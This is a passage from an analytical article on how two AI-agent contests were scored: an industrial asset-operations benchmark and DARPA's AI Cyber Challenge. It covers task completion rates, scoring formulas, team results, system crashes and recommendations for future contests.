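| Looking up equipment and sensor data | 2 | 52% | 80% |
| Matching types of failure to sensors | 2 | 58% | 71% |
| Identifying the available forecasting tools | 2 | 80% | 37% |
| Analysing work orders and events | 3 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Questions that combine several steps | 2 | 47% | 70% |

Work orders are records of maintenance jobs. One task asked which repairs on a machine maintenance staff could combine within a two-week period. Agents completed the three public work-order tasks in about 2 of 727 runs and never completed the hidden ones. All of these entries, including the winner, are therefore a poor choice for a maintenance manager who needs help with work orders. More than a quarter of the tasks had almost no effect on the ranking.

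The fourth hidden task that no agent completed was a question about what types of time-series analysis the system supported. All 35 runs scored zero on every measure, including the one for making things up. Patel and colleagues think the agents declined to answer. A fault in the question or the scoring could also explain the uniform zeros, especially as agents completed the corresponding public task 79% of the time.

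The tasks that nobody could complete also capped the scores. Four planning entries tied at the public maximum of 8 out of 11. One had made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter instructions, while another used instructions about 12 times as long, so the public planning leaderboard could not show whether the extra work had helped.

Across all runs, agents completed 47% of the hidden tasks and 43% of the public ones, and Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents had not overfitted. But the public figure includes every early and unsuccessful attempt, while the hidden figure mainly covers the teams' best entries. When Patel and colleagues compared the same entries on both sets, the average fell from 54.0 to 42.7 in planning and from 54.5 to 53.2 in execution. The failed time-series task alone could account for up to 9.1 of the 11.3 points lost in planning, so this comparison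 is not strong evidence of overfitting.

Another language model judged whether each agent had succeeded. Patel and colleagues checked 56 runs to see whether this judge favoured long or complicated work, and found that the runs it passed were shorter and used fewer steps. That is mildly reassuring, but agents that are stuck tend to keep going, so failed runs would be longer even if the judge were perfect. Comparing the judge's decisions with those of human experts would be a better test.

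### What the organisers would change

Patel and colleagues recommend putting every part of a score on the same scale and publishing the ranking under several sets of weights. They also want contests to test different skills in separate tracks, report a score for each skill, and preserve the exact code of every entry. The available archive of the winner's execution entry is incomplete, so other researchers cannot be sure what the winning agent did.

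They also suggest using more tasks or giving partial credit. Suppose two agents are equally good overall but get different results on 20% of tasks. With 11 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. With 141 tasks, the size of the public benchmark at the time, the standard deviation would be 3.8 points. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks, which would reduce it to 2.1 points. Running that many tasks for every attempt would be expensive, but the organisers could do it once for the finalists.

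Two of their other suggestions would help less. Giving harder tasks more weight would have made almost no difference, because nearly every agent got zero on the hardest ones. Running the hidden tasks from the start of the contest would help only if entrants did not see the scores, because otherwise the hidden set would become a second public leaderboard.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge combined findings and repairs

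The other contest, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had a clear winner. It tested systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 48 scored challenges containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, 79% more than the 219.4 of the runner-up, Trail of Bits.

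The official scoring guide, which AIxCC (2025) published before the final, awarded points for four things:

- **Finding:** up to 2 points for showing that a flaw exists.
- **Repair:** up to 6 points for a fix that removes the flaw and passes the software's tests.
- **Report assessment:** up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a report of a flaw is valid.
- **Bundle:** up to 7 points for correctly linking a finding, a repair and a report about the same flaw. A wrong link loses points.

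Findings, repairs and assessments lost value steadily over the time allowed, down to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of counted submissions that were correct. Suppose a system earns 1.5 points for demonstrating a flaw halfway through the time allowed and 3.75 for repairing it three-quarters of the way through. Linking the two adds half of their combined value, or 2.63, for a total of 7.88. If half of the system's submissions on that challenge are wrong, the factor is 0.94 and the total falls to 7.38. If three-quarters are wrong, the total falls to 5.38.

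The formula therefore penalized moderate error rates only lightly, deducting 6% for one bad repair per good one. Volunteers who maintain open-source software might consider reading that many bad repairs a much more serious problem.

| Team | Findings | Repairs | Assessments | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
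| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta led on findings, repairs and bundles, so no reasonable change in their weights would have cost it first place. Second place depended much more on the scoring rules. Bundles largely rewarded findings and repairs a second time, and without them Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 160.8 to 154.3. Only 32% of Theori's repairs counted as correct, and without the accuracy factor it would also have come second, by 227.0 to 220.0. Trail of Bits (2025) lists prizes of $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so either change would have been worth $1.5 million to Theori, assuming that the teams would have built the same systems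 under different rules.

### Systems that stopped halfway

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between Team Atlanta and the others to stability. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth phases, while Team Atlanta kept scoring throughout.

The likely trigger was Wireshark, a very large program that needed about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because teams chose which activity records to send to the organisers. Other failures are better documented. Lacrosse's system never recovered after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its repair points because of a submission bug, so it came sixth overall despite having the second-highest score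 for findings. Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

Zhang and colleagues tested standard tools on the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions to estimate how well the systems should have done. One widely used method found 34 of the flaws, and each of two general repair programs fixed about half. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying these methods reliably throughout the contest could have finished in the top three. This conclusion depends on running many jobs at once without problems, which most finalists found difficult and the laboratory tests avoided.

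Zhang and several co-authors belonged to Team Atlanta, and others worked for the contest's organisers. These ties are a reason for caution, but the team had little to gain by blaming its rivals' losses on crashes instead of weaker methods. The researchers also sent drafts to all seven finalists and based the scores on the official database.

### Is reliability part of being the best?

Reliability was a fair thing to score in this contest, because the organisers wanted systems that could protect software without supervision, and a system that fills its disk and stops cannot do that. Entrants knew that the final would run unattended, and they had three unscored rounds to prepare. Team Atlanta wrote that success demanded "extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches". Someone who needed to run one of the seven systems unchanged the next day had good reason to choose the winner.

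A researcher deciding which method to build on needs to know why a system lost points. A disk problem might take an engineer a day to fix, while a weak method for finding flaws might take years to improve, but the total score doesn't distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues write that a low score may reflect a lack of ability, an outage or a choice of strategy, and that they cannot tell which. A high score is more informative, because a system cannot find and repair flaws for 143 hours by accident.

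The result is limited evidence even of reliability, because each system had only one scored run. A system that crashes once can lose the points from every later challenge, so the 48 challenges are not independent pieces of evidence. Bootstrapping them would make the ranking look more certain than it is. If the Wireshark challenge had come in the last phase instead of the third, Trail of Bits might have scored far more with the same system.

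Cost further complicates the choice. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on computing and language models, compared with $40,000 for Trail of Bits and $32,000 for Theori. Theori earned 6.6 points per $1,000, and Team Atlanta earned 3.8. Part of this difference may be because a system that stops working also stops costing money, and because later points may be harder to earn than early ones.

Across all seven teams, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws, according to DARPA, up from 37% in the 2024 semifinal. One team's crash affects this combined figure less than it affects the ranking, but the figure doesn't help anyone choose between the systems. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers record enough of each system's activity to explain its failures, and enter a simple system of their own for comparison. The finalists have released their code, so researchers could also fix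 the known faults and run the systems again on the same challenges. A ranking from those runs would be a much better measure of the methods, though the original ranking would remain the better guide to how the systems performed without help.
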